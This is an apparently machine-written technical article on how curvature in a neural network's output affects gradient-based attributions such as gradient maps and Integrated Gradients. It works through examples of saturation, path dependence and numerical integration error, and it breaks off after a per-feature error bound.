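# How curvature in a model's output affects gradient-based explanations

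## Gradient explanations, integration paths and the meanings of curvature

Gradient-based explanations estimate how much each part of an input contributed to a machine-learning model's output. They start from the gradient, which lists the slope of the output with respect to each input feature. In an image classifier, for example, a pixel has a large slope if brightening it slightly would raise the score a lot, and a slope near zero if the score would barely change. Engineers use these methods to debug models, and researchers have applied them to ordinary images, retinal photographs, electrocardiograms, text and molecules.

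A gradient fully describes a function only if the function is linear. A neural network's output bends, so its gradient changes between nearby inputs, and a gradient-based explanation depends on where the gradients are taken. This bending is usually called curvature, but researchers use that word for at least five quantities, and a model can have a lot of one and none of another.

### Attribution in a small image classifier

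Suppose a network reads a 28-by-28-pixel greyscale picture of a handwritten digit and returns ten scores, one for each digit. The picture is a list of 784 numbers x = (x₁, …, x₇₈₄), ranging from 0 for black to 1 for white, and f(x) is one of the ten scores, say the score for "3". An attribution is a second list of 784 numbers, each measuring how much one pixel contributed to f(x). Colouring each pixel by its number gives a picture called a saliency map.

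The attribution that takes the least computation is the gradient itself, ∇f(x), called the gradient map. Its i-th entry is the partial derivative ∂f/∂xᵢ, the rate at which the score changes as pixel i brightens and the other 783 stay fixed. A common variant, gradient × input, multiplies each entry by the pixel's value, giving xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ.

Multiplying the gradient by the input makes sense for linear models. If f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, then wᵢxᵢ is exactly what feature i adds to the output, and practitioners routinely inspect these products to debug linear models. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, treat the gradient as the natural analogue of the coefficients for a deep network. They also give a small example in which the analogy fails. Let f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where x is a single number and ReLU, the rectified linear unit, keeps positive numbers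 unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. This function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so the gradient map and gradient × input both give x a score of zero, although x is the only feature and moved the output from 0 to 1. The function is saturated beyond x = 1, meaning that the output hardly changes there even though the feature matters to the prediction.

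### Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients (IG), the method that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed in reply, averages the slope over a whole journey to the input. The journey needs a starting point, the baseline b: an input that is meant to lack the relevant features. For the digit classifier an all-black picture is the usual choice. Write d = x − b for the input minus the baseline. The integration path is the straight line b + αd, with α running from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input, and the attribution to feature i is

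IGᵢ(x) = dᵢ × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (b + αd) dα.

The integral is the average slope with respect to feature i along the path, and dᵢ is the distance that feature i moves. In the one-variable example, with baseline 0 and input 2, the slope is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second half. The average slope is ½ and d is 2, so IG gives x a score of 1, which equals the whole change in the output.

The score equals the whole change because the attributions always add up to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline, a property called completeness. The output along the path is g(α) = f(b + αd), and by the chain rule its slope g′(α) is the sum over features of dᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ. Integrating g′ from 0 to 1 gives f(x) − f(b), and integrating the sum term by term gives the sum of all the IGᵢ, so the two are equal.

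Completeness fixes the total attribution but not how it is divided among the features, which depends on the baseline. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, give the example of f = x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1). From the baseline (0, 0), IG gives each feature ½. From the baseline (1, 0), it gives the first feature 0 and the second 1, because only the second feature moves. Both answers are correct, because each compares the input with a different baseline. For the same reason that the first feature scores zero here, every black pixel in an image scores zero against a black baseline (dᵢ = 0), even if black pixels make up the object, as *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) points out.

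### The Hessian and five quantities called curvature

Second derivatives describe how slopes change. The Hessian H is the matrix of all of them. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the slope for feature i changes as feature j changes. For the digit classifier, H has 784 rows and 784 columns. If the input moves by a small step ε, the gradient changes by approximately Hε. A linear function has a Hessian of zeros, so its gradient is the same everywhere.

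The second derivative of the output along the path is g″(α) = dᵀHd, where the raised T turns the column of numbers d into a row, so that the product is a single number at each α. It is the bend in a plot of the output against α. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* has such a plot for Inception V4, an image classifier with a thousand classes. The score for the correct class rises steeply at small α, then flattens, and barely changes as the path approaches the input. This is curvature along the path, concentrated near the baseline.

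The vector Hd contains more information than dᵀHd because it has one entry per feature. Its i-th entry is the rate at which the slope for feature i changes along the path, and IG averages over these changes when it computes each score. The number dᵀHd is the sum of the entries of Hd, each weighted by dᵢ, so large terms can cancel. For example, if f = x₁² − x₂², with baseline (1, 0) and input (2, 1), then d = (1, 1). The output along the path is 1 + 2α, which is a straight line, so dᵀHd is zero throughout. But Hd is (2, −2), because the slope for x₁ rises from 2 to 4 while the slope for x₂ falls from 0 to −2. IG gives scores of 3 and −1, whereas multiplying d by the gradient at the input alone gives 4 and −2. Both pairs add up to 2, the true change in output, so checking the total would not reveal that the second pair divides it wrongly between the features.

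The largest absolute value among the eigenvalues of H is the fastest rate at which the gradient can change per unit of distance in any direction. The path from the baseline may run in a very different direction from the one in which this maximum occurs. Machine-learning papers often call the maximum the spectral norm of the Hessian, or just its norm, ‖H‖. Some use the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which is never smaller.

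Level-set curvature describes how sharply a surface of constant score bends. The pictures to which the network gives exactly the same score as x form such a surface in the 784-dimensional space of pictures, and the gradient at each point is perpendicular to it. If the surface bends sharply, moving a short distance along it changes the gradient's direction while the score stays constant. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) argue in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* that this bending is why small changes to a picture can so easily change its explanation. They measure it by dividing the gradient by its length, which leaves only the direction, and calculating how fast that direction turns along the surface. For a direction u of length 1 within the surface, differentiation gives the curvature as |uᵀHu| / ‖∇f‖. The extreme values over the possible directions are among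 the principal curvatures of the surface, of which there are 783 for the digit classifier.

Normalized curvature, ‖H‖ / ‖∇f‖, compares the largest possible change in the gradient with the gradient's current size. *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2022) proposed it, with a tiny constant in the denominator to avoid division by zero, because ‖H‖ alone depends on the scale of the output as well as its curvature. Multiplying a model's outputs by ten makes ‖H‖ ten times larger, although the model is no less linear. Models that resist adversarial attack tend to have small gradients, which is enough to make their Hessians small, so comparing models by ‖H‖ could make these look more linear than they are. Dividing by ‖∇f‖ removes the effect of scale. To second order, the error of a linear approximation over a step of length r, divided by ‖∇f‖,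 is at most half the normalized curvature times r².

Normalized curvature is never smaller than level-set curvature, because |uᵀHu| cannot exceed ‖H‖ when u has length 1. The gap can be arbitrarily large.

### A model that bends without turning

The clearest case of such a gap is a model of the form f(x) = h(w·x), which passes a weighted sum w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … through a one-variable function h. In logistic regression, for example, h is the S-shaped logistic function. We assume below that h is smooth and increasing.

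For a model f(x) = h(w·x) with h′ > 0, the gradient is h′(w·x) w, a positive multiple of w, so only its length can change as x moves. The Hessian H is h″(w·x) wwᵀ. Any step u along a level set keeps w·x constant, so u is at right angles to w and uᵀHu is zero. The level sets are flat, however sharply h bends. But along a path with direction d, dᵀHd equals h″(w·x)(w·d)², which can be large when h″ is large.

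Integrated Gradients takes a simple form here. Since every slope is the same function h′ times a constant wᵢ, the integral is the same for all features, and

IGᵢ = wᵢdᵢ × (f(x) − f(b)) / (w·d),

provided that w·d is not zero. The function h enters only through the total change. The division among features, in proportion to wᵢdᵢ, is the one a linear model with weights w would get.

For example, if w = (3, 1), h is the logistic function and the path runs from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the output rises from 0.5 to 0.982. IG splits this rise of 0.482 into 0.362 and 0.121, a ratio of three to one. Gradient × input uses only the nearly flat slope at the end of the path and gives 0.053 and 0.018. These add up to about a seventh of the true change, but their ratio is still three to one, so a saliency map rescaled for display would look identical. This kind of curvature distorts the size of the scores but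 doesn't change the ranking of the features.

Whether the three-to-one split is right is partly a matter of convention. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) makes it an axiom, called proportionality. Under this axiom, if the output depends only on the sum of the inputs, each input's attribution (from a baseline of zero) should be proportional to its size. A further axiom requires that a change of units, such as from Fahrenheit to Celsius, not affect the attributions, which extends the rule from plain sums to weighted sums. Only IG satisfies these two axioms together with three more conditions. The idea of proportionality comes from cost sharing, where investors who contribute equal amounts should receive equal payouts, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn concede that it looks more natural there than in machine learning.

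The table sets this logistic model beside the function x₁² − x₂² from above, with each quantity evaluated at the input.

| Quantity at the input | Logistic of 3x₁ + x₂, from (0, 0) to (1, 1) | x₁² − x₂², from (1, 0) to (2, 1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Second derivative along the path, dᵀHd | −0.27 | 0 |
| Change of each slope along the path, Hd | (−0.20, −0.07) | (2, −2) |
| Largest eigenvalue of H, in absolute value | 0.17 | 2 |
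| Level-set curvature | 0 | 0.27 |
| Normalized curvature | 3.05 | 0.45 |

Which of the two models is more curved depends on the kind of curvature measured. The logistic model bends along its path and has flat level sets, while the other is straight along its path and has curved level sets. The logistic model is less curved by the Hessian's largest eigenvalue but more curved by normalized curvature, because its gradient at the input is almost zero. The two measures can even move in opposite directions within one model. Between a quarter of the way along the logistic path and the input, the largest eigenvalue falls from 0.91 to a fifth of that, while the normalized curvature doubles from 1.46. This problem generally arises in saturated regions, where the Hessian may be small only because all the model's derivatives are small.

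### The bend of the path itself

"Curvature along the path" refers to curvature in the model's output, not in the path itself. IG uses a straight path, but Sundararajan and colleagues define a wider class, path methods, which allows any smooth path γ(α) from baseline to input. For each feature, a path method integrates the output's slope with respect to that feature at γ(α), multiplied by the feature's rate of change with α. Completeness holds for every such path by the same argument as before.

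If the route is curved, the second derivative of the output with respect to α is γ′ᵀHγ′, which comes from the model, plus ∇f·γ″, which comes from the route. On a straight line γ″ is zero, so only the first term remains. On a curved route, even a linear model produces a bent plot of output against α. The plot would be misleading because a linear model's attributions are wᵢdᵢ on every route.

The attributions change only when both the model's output and the path bend. In the logistic model, a path that moves x₁ from 0 to 1 first and x₂ afterwards assigns the first feature all the change up to h(3), which is 0.453, and the second the remaining 0.029. The straight path gave 0.362 and 0.121. The ratio rises from 3:1 to more than 15:1, although the model, the baseline and the total are unchanged.

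### Kinks in ReLU networks

All these formulas presuppose second derivatives, and for the most common kind of network that is a problem. A network built from linear layers and ReLUs is piecewise linear. Its input space falls into a great many regions, each with its own on-off pattern of ReLUs, and within a region the network is a linear function with a constant gradient. The Hessian is therefore zero in the interior of every region, which is to say almost everywhere. On the boundaries, where some ReLU switches on or off, the gradient jumps and the second derivative does not exist. (This applies to the raw class scores. Converting them to probabilities with a softmax adds smooth curvature on top.)

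A ReLU network has curvature even though its Hessian at a typical image is zero. For example, the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) has a second derivative of zero everywhere except at x = 1, where a kink changes the slope from 1 to 0. In more dimensions, the level sets are flat facets that meet at edges, which Dombrowski and colleagues describe as points of divergent curvature.

The standard remedy is to smooth out the kinks. Softplus with parameter β, the function (1/β) log(1 + exp(βz)), is smooth for any β and follows ReLU closely when β is large. Its slope still rises from 0 to 1 as z increases, but gradually, over a range of width roughly 1/β around zero. Its second derivative peaks at β/4, and the area under the second derivative's curve is 1 for every β, so smoothing spreads the bend out without removing it. Srinivas and colleagues calculate the normalized curvature of softplus as β times one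 minus its slope, which never exceeds β. A small β therefore limits the curvature of each unit, but it also changes the function more, since softplus exceeds ReLU by 0.69/β at z = 0. A ReLU network whose units are replaced with softplus is a surrogate for the original, and an explanation computed on it describes the surrogate rather than the original network.

Replacing ReLU with softplus usually changes IG attributions little when β is large. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that the softplus network's attributions converge to the ReLU network's as β grows, provided that no stretch of the path lies along a kink. This condition fails for f = max(x₁, x₂) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). The straight path lies entirely along the kink, where the partial derivatives don't exist, so IG is undefined.

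A model can also have kinks that the integration path never crosses. Sarpong and Commey list gradient × input as complete only for linear models, which is a little too strict. It is also complete for a ReLU network without bias terms (the constants that layers usually add), because doubling such a network's input doubles its output. The network stays in one linear region along the line from the all-zero picture to x, so gradient × input and IG agree exactly. A step off that line may still cross a kink and change the gradient's direction.

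### Faithfulness and stability

One way curvature matters to explanations is through their faithfulness, which is how well an explanation matches what the model computes, as judged by a stated test. The test must be stated because, as Sarpong and Commey note, there is no ground-truth attribution to compare with. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with f = min(x₁, x₂), baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). IG assigns the whole change to x₁, which determines the output because it is the smaller input. The Shapley–Shubik method, which averages over all orders in which the features could switch from baseline to input, gives each feature half. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective".

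Stability is how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. It can be measured without assuming anything about what the model computes. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) measures it by the largest change in the explanation within a given radius of the input, and notes that a constant explanation, the same map for every picture whatever the model does, minimizes this quantity. Such a map tells the reader nothing about the model, so stability does not imply faithfulness.

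An explanation can change sharply between nearly identical inputs and still be correct about the model, as max(x₁, x₂) shows. With baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 0.99), x₁ is the larger feature along the whole path, so integrated gradients (IG) gives x₁ a score of 1 and x₂ a score of 0. At (0.99, 1) the scores are reversed, although the output is still 1. Both explanations are correct because the function returns whichever feature is larger, and an explanation that changed gradually between the two inputs would blur that abrupt switch. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) gives the general result. If the model has kinks from ReLU or max, there may be no fixed multiple of the change in the input that bounds the change in IG. If the model is smooth, such a multiple exists, and for pixels between 0 and 1 it is at most M + L/2, where M is the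 largest absolute slope for that pixel and L is the largest ‖H‖ anywhere.

*On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* warns that lowering sensitivity may therefore make explanations less faithful to the model. *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (2020) scores the two properties separately. It measures faithfulness by replacing features with baseline values, and stability by comparing the explanations of neighbouring inputs.

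## How a curved output distorts gradients and path attributions

The gradient at an input correctly predicts the effect of a tiny change to that input. An attribution usually concerns a much larger change, from the baseline b to the input x. The gradient's prediction can be badly wrong over that distance, and the size of the error depends on how the output curves between b and x.

### The error of a single gradient

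Suppose we multiply each slope at the input by dᵢ, the distance its feature has moved from the baseline. (With a baseline of zeros, this is gradient × input.) The products add up to ∇f(x)·d, which would be the change in the output if the slopes had stayed the same all the way. Taylor's theorem gives the true change:

f(x) − f(b) = ∇f(x)·d − ½ dᵀHd + terms of third and higher order in d,

where H is the Hessian at x. To leading order, then, the single gradient is off by half the second derivative along the path. It overestimates the change if the output is curving upwards and underestimates it if the output is levelling off.

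The leading term approximates the error well only over short distances. For f = x⁴ at x = 1, the slope is 4 and the second derivative is 12. From a baseline of 0.9, the gradient predicts a rise of 0.4 and the true rise is 0.344, so the error is 0.056, close to the leading term's 0.06. Halving the distance cuts the error to about a quarter. From a baseline of 0, the gradient predicts a rise of 4, but the true rise is 1. Subtracting the second-order term gives −2, so both estimates are off by 3, in opposite directions.

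Integration by parts gives an exact formula. With g(α) for the output along the path, as before,

f(x) − f(b) = ∇f(x)·d − ∫₀¹ α g″(α) dα.

The error depends on the bending along the whole path, so the Hessian at the input may be a poor guide to it. Saturation is the extreme case. For 1 − ReLU(1 − x), with baseline 0 and input 2, the gradient at the input is zero, so it captures none of the output's rise of 1. The second derivative there is also zero, so measuring curvature at the input would not reveal the problem, and the second-order correction adds nothing. All the bending happens at a kink halfway along the path, where the slope of g drops from 2 to 0. In the integral, this drop counts as a second derivative with total area −2 at α = ½, which gives an error of 1.

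### What Integrated Gradients repairs

The same integration by parts, done for one feature at a time, shows what IG changes by using the average slope:

IGᵢ = dᵢ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x) − dᵢ ∫₀¹ α (Hd)ᵢ dα.

The corrections add up to exactly the change that the single gradient missed, whatever the curvature. If only one feature differs from the baseline, that feature gets the whole change. If two or more differ, the total still has to be divided among them.

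A simple example is f = x₁x₂ with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). The output rises by 1. Both slopes at the input are 1, so a linear estimate from the gradient there gives a rise of 2. On the straight path, IG gives each feature ½. If x₁ moves first, the output stays at 0 until x₂ moves, so the scores are 0 for x₁ and 1 for x₂. Moving x₂ first reverses these scores. On all three paths, the scores add up to 1, the actual rise.

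The division of x₁x₂ between its features is ambiguous because the nonzero entries of H are off the diagonal, so each feature's slope depends on the other feature. For f = ½x₁² + ½x₂², they are on the diagonal, so each feature's slope depends only on that feature, and each feature gets ½ on every path. Both functions follow α² on the straight path, so the bend in the output does not explain the difference. At every point of that path, they also have the same gradient, dᵀHd, Hd, largest eigenvalue of H in absolute value, normalized curvature and sharpness of level sets. None of the five kinds of curvature therefore distinguishes a function with an ambiguous division from one without.

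### When the path makes no difference

More generally, suppose f has continuous second derivatives and every feature differs between baseline and input. A monotone path from baseline to input may have corners, but each feature moves only towards its input value, so the path stays in the box of points whose features all lie between their baseline and input values. Each feature's attribution is the same on all these paths exactly when the mixed second derivatives ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ, with i ≠ j, are zero throughout the box. Equivalently, f is a sum of one-feature functions on the box, f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ).

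If the mixed derivatives are zero, the slope for feature i depends on xᵢ alone, and integrating it gives a one-feature function fᵢ. The difference between f and the sum of these functions has zero gradient, so it is a constant, which can be added to any one of the fᵢ to make the sum equal f. A path method integrates fᵢ′ as xᵢ moves from bᵢ to its final value, so feature i's attribution is fᵢ(xᵢ) − fᵢ(bᵢ) on every path.

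For the converse, take a small rectangle inside the box, on which only xᵢ and xⱼ vary. Suppose two paths from the baseline to the input are identical except between the rectangle's near and far corners, where they follow its sides, one changing xᵢ first and the other changing xⱼ first. Their attributions to feature i differ by the integral of ∂f/∂xᵢ along one side minus the integral along the opposite side. Up to sign, this difference is the integral of ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ over the rectangle. If attributions don't depend on the path, this integral is zero for every rectangle, however small, so ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ must be zero everywhere if it is continuous.

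By the same argument, the attributions to feature i from two monotone paths can differ by at most |dᵢ| Σⱼ≠ᵢ |dⱼ| Mᵢⱼ, where Mᵢⱼ is the largest absolute value in the box of the output's mixed derivative with respect to features i and j. For x₁x₂ this bound is 1, and the attributions from the two paths that move one feature at a time differ by exactly that much.

The table compares five functions, all with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1).

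| Function | Largest eigenvalue of H in the box, in absolute value | True change | Slope at the input × dᵢ | IG | Score for x₁ on monotone paths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x₁x₂ | 1 | 1 | 1, 1 | ½, ½ | 0 to 1 |
| ½x₁² + ½x₂² | 1 | 1 | 1, 1 | ½, ½ | always ½ |
| x₁⁴ + x₂ | 12 | 2 | 4, 1 | 1, 1 | always 1 |
| Logistic of 3x₁ + x₂ | 0.96 | 0.48 | 0.05, 0.02 | 0.36, 0.12 | 0.25 to 0.45 |
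| 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂) | undefined at the kink | 1 | 0, 0 | ½, ½ | 0 to 1 |

The scores for x₁⁴ + x₂ don't depend on the path, even though its Hessian is by far the largest. The logistic model's scores depend on the path despite its flat level sets, because its S-shaped curve is applied to a sum of features, which makes the slope for each feature depend on the other. The last row is the saturation example with two features instead of one. Either feature alone can saturate the output, so the one that moves first gets all the credit. A unit in an image network usually combines many pixels, so its saturation nearly always involves interactions between them as well.

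Interaction also depends on how the features are defined. If the logistic model's only feature were the sum 3x₁ + x₂, there would be no interaction to divide between features.

### Choosing a division by axiom

The function doesn't determine how to divide the output between the features, so the division needs another basis. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn defend IG's choice with the product x₁¹⁰⁰x₂, at the input (2, 2) with a baseline of zeros. The output is 2¹⁰¹. IG gives x₁ a share of 100/101 and x₂ a share of 1/101, in proportion to how often each occurs as a factor. The Shapley–Shubik method gives each half. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn consider the equal split naive, given the structure of the function. But setting either feature to zero makes the output zero, which is a reasonable argument for equal shares.

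Axioms rule out fewer paths than the original IG paper suggested. Sundararajan and colleagues claimed that only path methods satisfy completeness, linearity, implementation invariance (equal functions get equal attributions) and a rule that gives zero to features the model ignores. Lundstrom and colleagues point out that the theorem behind this claim comes from cost sharing, where functions never decrease and scores are never negative. Without those restrictions, the four axioms also allow paths that double back. For x₁x₂ with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 0), a path can raise x₂ to 1, then raise x₁, then lower x₂ again. This gives x₁ a score of 1 and x₂ a score of −1, although x₂ ends where it started and the output hasn't changed. Lundstrom and colleagues exclude such results with a further axiom, non-decreasing positivity, which forbids negative scores when the output never falls on any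 monotone path from baseline to input.

This still allows all monotone paths, as well as averages over them. The Shapley–Shubik average satisfies all seven axioms listed in *Explainable Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Butler, Feng and Djurić, 2024), including symmetry between interchangeable features. The axioms therefore don't determine IG uniquely, contrary to the paper's claim. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn derive the straight line from symmetry, but only by considering single monotone paths and requiring that the scores stay the same when units change.

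### Attribution from the flat part of the path

In the one-feature saturation example, the flat part of the path adds nothing to IG because the gradient there is zero. *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues, 2020) found that the flat part does contribute to IG in three image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

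Their method, Split IG, cuts the path at α*, the first point where the output has passed 90% of its total change. Left IG integrates from the baseline to α*, and Right IG integrates from α* to the input. The two add up to ordinary IG. By completeness, the Left IG scores sum to 90% of the change in output and the Right IG scores sum to 10%. Miglani and colleagues used the logit for the labelled class (its raw score before the softmax) as the output, with a baseline of zeros and 200 integration steps. They averaged over 2,500 images.

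| Average result | Inception-v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-19 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cut point α* | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.49 |
| Length of Right IG ÷ length of Left IG | 2.48 | 1.77 | 1.73 |
| Cosine similarity, Left IG and Right IG | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.47 |
| Cosine similarity, Left IG and ordinary IG | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Cosine similarity, Right IG and ordinary IG | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.87 |

A map's length here is the square root of the sum of its squared scores. In Inception-v3, the flat part of the path supplied a tenth of the change in output, but its map (Right IG) was two and a half times as long as the map from the rest of the path. The two maps had little in common, and ordinary IG looked more like Right IG. Even with the cut at 99% of the change, Right IG was longer than the other map in Inception-v3 (1.57 times as long) and slightly longer in ResNet-50 (1.05 times), but shorter in VGG-19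 (0.76 times).

This is possible because a flat output implies only that ∇f·d is close to zero. The gradient itself can be large if it is nearly perpendicular to the path. Suppose that beyond α* the slopes for two pixels are 5 and −5, and both pixels brighten by 1 over the whole path. Their effects cancel, so the output stays constant. But if this stretch takes up 70% of the path, IG adds 3.5 to one pixel's score and subtracts 3.5 from the other's. Miglani and colleagues found that the gradient's magnitude peaks where the logit climbs and stays well above zero afterwards. They explain the size of Right IG by the length of the flat stretch. That explanation fits Inception-v3, but in VGG-19 the stretches before and after α* are about equally long on average, and Right IG is still 1.73 times as large. A few images with very early cuts could account for some of this, since 1.73 is an average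 of ratios.

They then compared the maps on faithfulness and stability. To test faithfulness, they replaced pixels with zeros, once starting from the highest-scoring and once from the lowest-scoring, and measured the area between the two output curves. A larger area means the ranking better separates pixels that matter from pixels that don't. To test stability, they measured the largest relative change in the map over ten small random perturbations of the image.

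| Test | Map | Inception-v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-19 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Area between curves (higher is better) | Left IG | 0.284 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| | Ordinary IG | 0.249 | 0.146 | 0.128 |
| | Right IG | 0.157 | 0.088 | 0.081 |
| Sensitivity (lower is better) | Left IG | 0.534 | 0.771 | 0.597 |
| | Ordinary IG | 0.571 | 0.807 | 0.712 |
| | Right IG | 0.671 | 0.915 | 0.896 |

Dropping the flat part improved the area by 11% to 17% and lowered the sensitivity by 5% to 16%. The three maps rank in the same order in all three networks, which makes the result fairly convincing for ImageNet classifiers of this kind. Miglani and colleagues call for tests beyond image classification.

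It is less clear what Left IG explains. Substituting α*d for d in the definition of IG shows that Left IG is exactly the ordinary IG map for the input b + α*d. For Inception-v3, this input is on average the original picture faded to 28% of its contrast. The network's logits for the faded and original pictures are close, but it may compute them differently.

Discarding gradients from a flat stretch isn't safe in general either. For f = min(2x₁, 1) + x₂ − x₃, with every feature going from 0 to 1, the attributions are 1, 1 and −1 on every path, because f is a sum of one-feature functions. On the straight path, the output climbs to 1 by the midpoint and then stays there, because the first term stops changing and the effects of x₂ and x₃ cancel. Left IG stops at α* = 0.45 and gives 0.9, 0.45 and −0.45, so it loses more than half the effect of x₂ and x₃, which matter as much as x₁, even though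 the gradients on the flat stretch were right. The case for Left IG therefore has to rest on measurements in particular networks, not on the flatness of the output alone.

Explaining a class's softmax probability p instead of its logit multiplies the gradient of the class's own logit by p(1 − p). This factor is about 0.01 at p = 0.99, compared with 0.25 at p = 0.5. If the probability approaches 1 on the plateau, the softmax suppresses much of what the plateau would have added to the attribution. Miglani and colleagues note that this effect depends on the final probability and does not solve the problem in general. They advise users to plot the output and the gradients along the path before relying on an IG map.

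### Later accounts of saturation

Later authors mostly agreed on the problem but looked for a less abrupt fix than cutting the path. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (Walker, Jha and colleagues, 2023) objects that Left IG gives every gradient a weight of either one or zero. It instead weights each gradient by g′(α), the rate at which the output changes at that point on the path. It justifies this with a new axiom that a point where g′ is zero should contribute nothing to the attribution.

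The axiom conflicts with the accepted attributions for linear models. For f = x₁ − x₂, with both features going from 0 to 1, g′ is zero throughout, so the method gives both features a score of zero. The standard attributions are 1 and −1, which Butler and colleagues call the canonical choice for a linear model. Walker and colleagues also say their method keeps IG's axioms, including completeness, but their formula makes the scores add up to the integral of g′² instead of the change in output. On the saturation example, where the output rises by 1, the formula gives a score of 2.

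Their ImageNet experiments found better results than IG and Left IG in three networks on insertion and deletion tests, which reveal or hide pixels in order of their scores and track the output. These tests mainly assess how a method ranks pixels, so scores that add up to the wrong total do not count against it. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) points out a more basic limitation, which is that the tests measure how the output responds along one sequence of altered images and do not constrain the internal computation that produces it.

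Zhuo and Ge (2024), in *IG²*, describe saturation geometrically, as a stretch where the gradient and the path point in dissimilar directions. This description fits the cancellation in Miglani and colleagues' results better than "flat" does. IG² responds to saturation by changing both the path and the baseline. Zhuo and Ge's toy example, however, shows an interaction between features rather than saturation. For f = max(x₁, x₂ − 1), with baseline (0, 0) and input (3, 3), IG gives x₁ a score of 3 and x₂ a score of 0, a zero they find unintuitive. The output on the straight path is 3α, which rises steadily, and x₂ scores 0 because it would matter only if x₁ were lower. Moving x₂ first, from the same baseline, gives x₁ a score of 1 and x₂ a score of 2.

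Their benchmark also suggests that flat stretches are only part of IG's problem. On ImageNet, Guided IG, which bends the path to avoid saturated regions, raised the insertion score from plain IG's 0.476 to 0.545 but did slightly worse on deletion (0.212 against 0.205, where lower is better). Expected IG, which keeps straight paths and averages over baselines drawn from the training data, did better than Guided IG on both tests, scoring 0.557 on insertion and 0.116 on deletion.

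Papers disagree about which regions of the path distort the scores. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) trains a small network to separate two interleaved crescents of points. The trained network is nearly constant except near the boundary between the classes, where its gradients are steep. For some inputs, the straight path runs mostly through this steep region, and the paper attributes the misleading IG scores to the steep gradients. It proposes a path that avoids them, whereas Left IG keeps the steep part and discards the flat one. Both diagnoses can involve the same cancellation. Completeness requires the scores to sum to the change in output, so if a path collects large gradients over a long distance and the output changes little overall, most of their contributions must cancel. This can happen on the plateau of an image classifier or along a class boundary.

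### Which curvature lowers faithfulness

Papers on attribution often say that high curvature makes explanations less faithful, but the arguments in one of them, *Unlearning-based Neural Interpretations* (2024), do not establish this. The paper describes curvature along the path as a key factor in both the sensitivity and the faithfulness of attributions, and credits this to Dombrowski and colleagues, whose argument was about level-set curvature and stability. It adds that a sum over a few steps approximates the integral less accurately when the output is curved, which is true but concerns the calculation and not IG itself. It also argues that small Hessian eigenvalues near the path keep the gradients from varying much under small perturbations, which supports a claim about stability, not faithfulness.

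The claim that curvature distorts explanations is largely correct for a single gradient. If the test is whether the scores add up to the change in output, the error is the integral of αg″(α), where g(α) is the model's output at point α on the path, so curvature along the path causes it. But bends in opposite directions can cancel, and a model can bend sharply in directions the path never takes without adding to this error.

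For exact IG, curvature along the path has no effect on the total attribution, and by itself it doesn't indicate how that total is divided among the features. Miglani and colleagues' results also count against the simple claim that curvature distorts attributions. Left IG, which covers the steep climb and much of the bend at its top, scored best for faithfulness, while Right IG, which covers the stretch where the logit was nearly constant, scored worst. The gradient's direction changed between the two stretches, as their low cosine similarity shows. This change isn't visible in a plot of the output against α, because the plot's slope depends only on the gradient's component along the path.

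Mixed second derivatives, however, do make IG differ from a direct test of the model. One such test sets a feature back to its baseline value and records how far the output falls. This drop equals the feature's attribution on a path where it moves last. IG can therefore differ from the test by no more than the bound on disagreement between paths, and the two agree exactly if the features don't interact. For ½x₁² + ½x₂², removing either feature lowers the output by ½, which is its IG score. For x₁x₂, removing either feature lowers the output by 1, twice its IG score. A test that starts from the baseline and adds one feature at a time gives 0 for both factors of the product, so IG's scores of ½ are too high by ½ on that test.

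## Error from integrating a curved output in a few steps

The results so far concern the exact integral in IG's definition, but software usually approximates it with a sum over B points on the path. If the slopes change between those points, the sum differs from the integral. Curvature along the path can therefore make the approximate IG scores add up to the wrong total, although it doesn't affect the total of the exact scores.

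### The error bound for one feature

Sundararajan and colleagues divide the path into B equal steps and take the gradient at the end of each one. Write sᵢ(α) for the slope ∂f/∂xᵢ at the point b + αd. The approximate score for feature i is then

(dᵢ/B) × [sᵢ(1/B) + sᵢ(2/B) + … + sᵢ(1)].

This is a right-endpoint sum. It treats the slope at the end of each step as the slope throughout that step.

The slope sᵢ changes along the path at the rate (Hd)ᵢ. Let Mᵢ be the largest value of |(Hd)ᵢ| on the path. At a distance u before the end of a step, the slope differs from the end slope by at most Mᵢu. Integrating Mᵢu over a step of length 1/B gives Mᵢ/(2B²). There are B steps, and the score multiplies everything by dᵢ, so

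error for feature i ≤ |dᵢ| Mᵢ / (2B).

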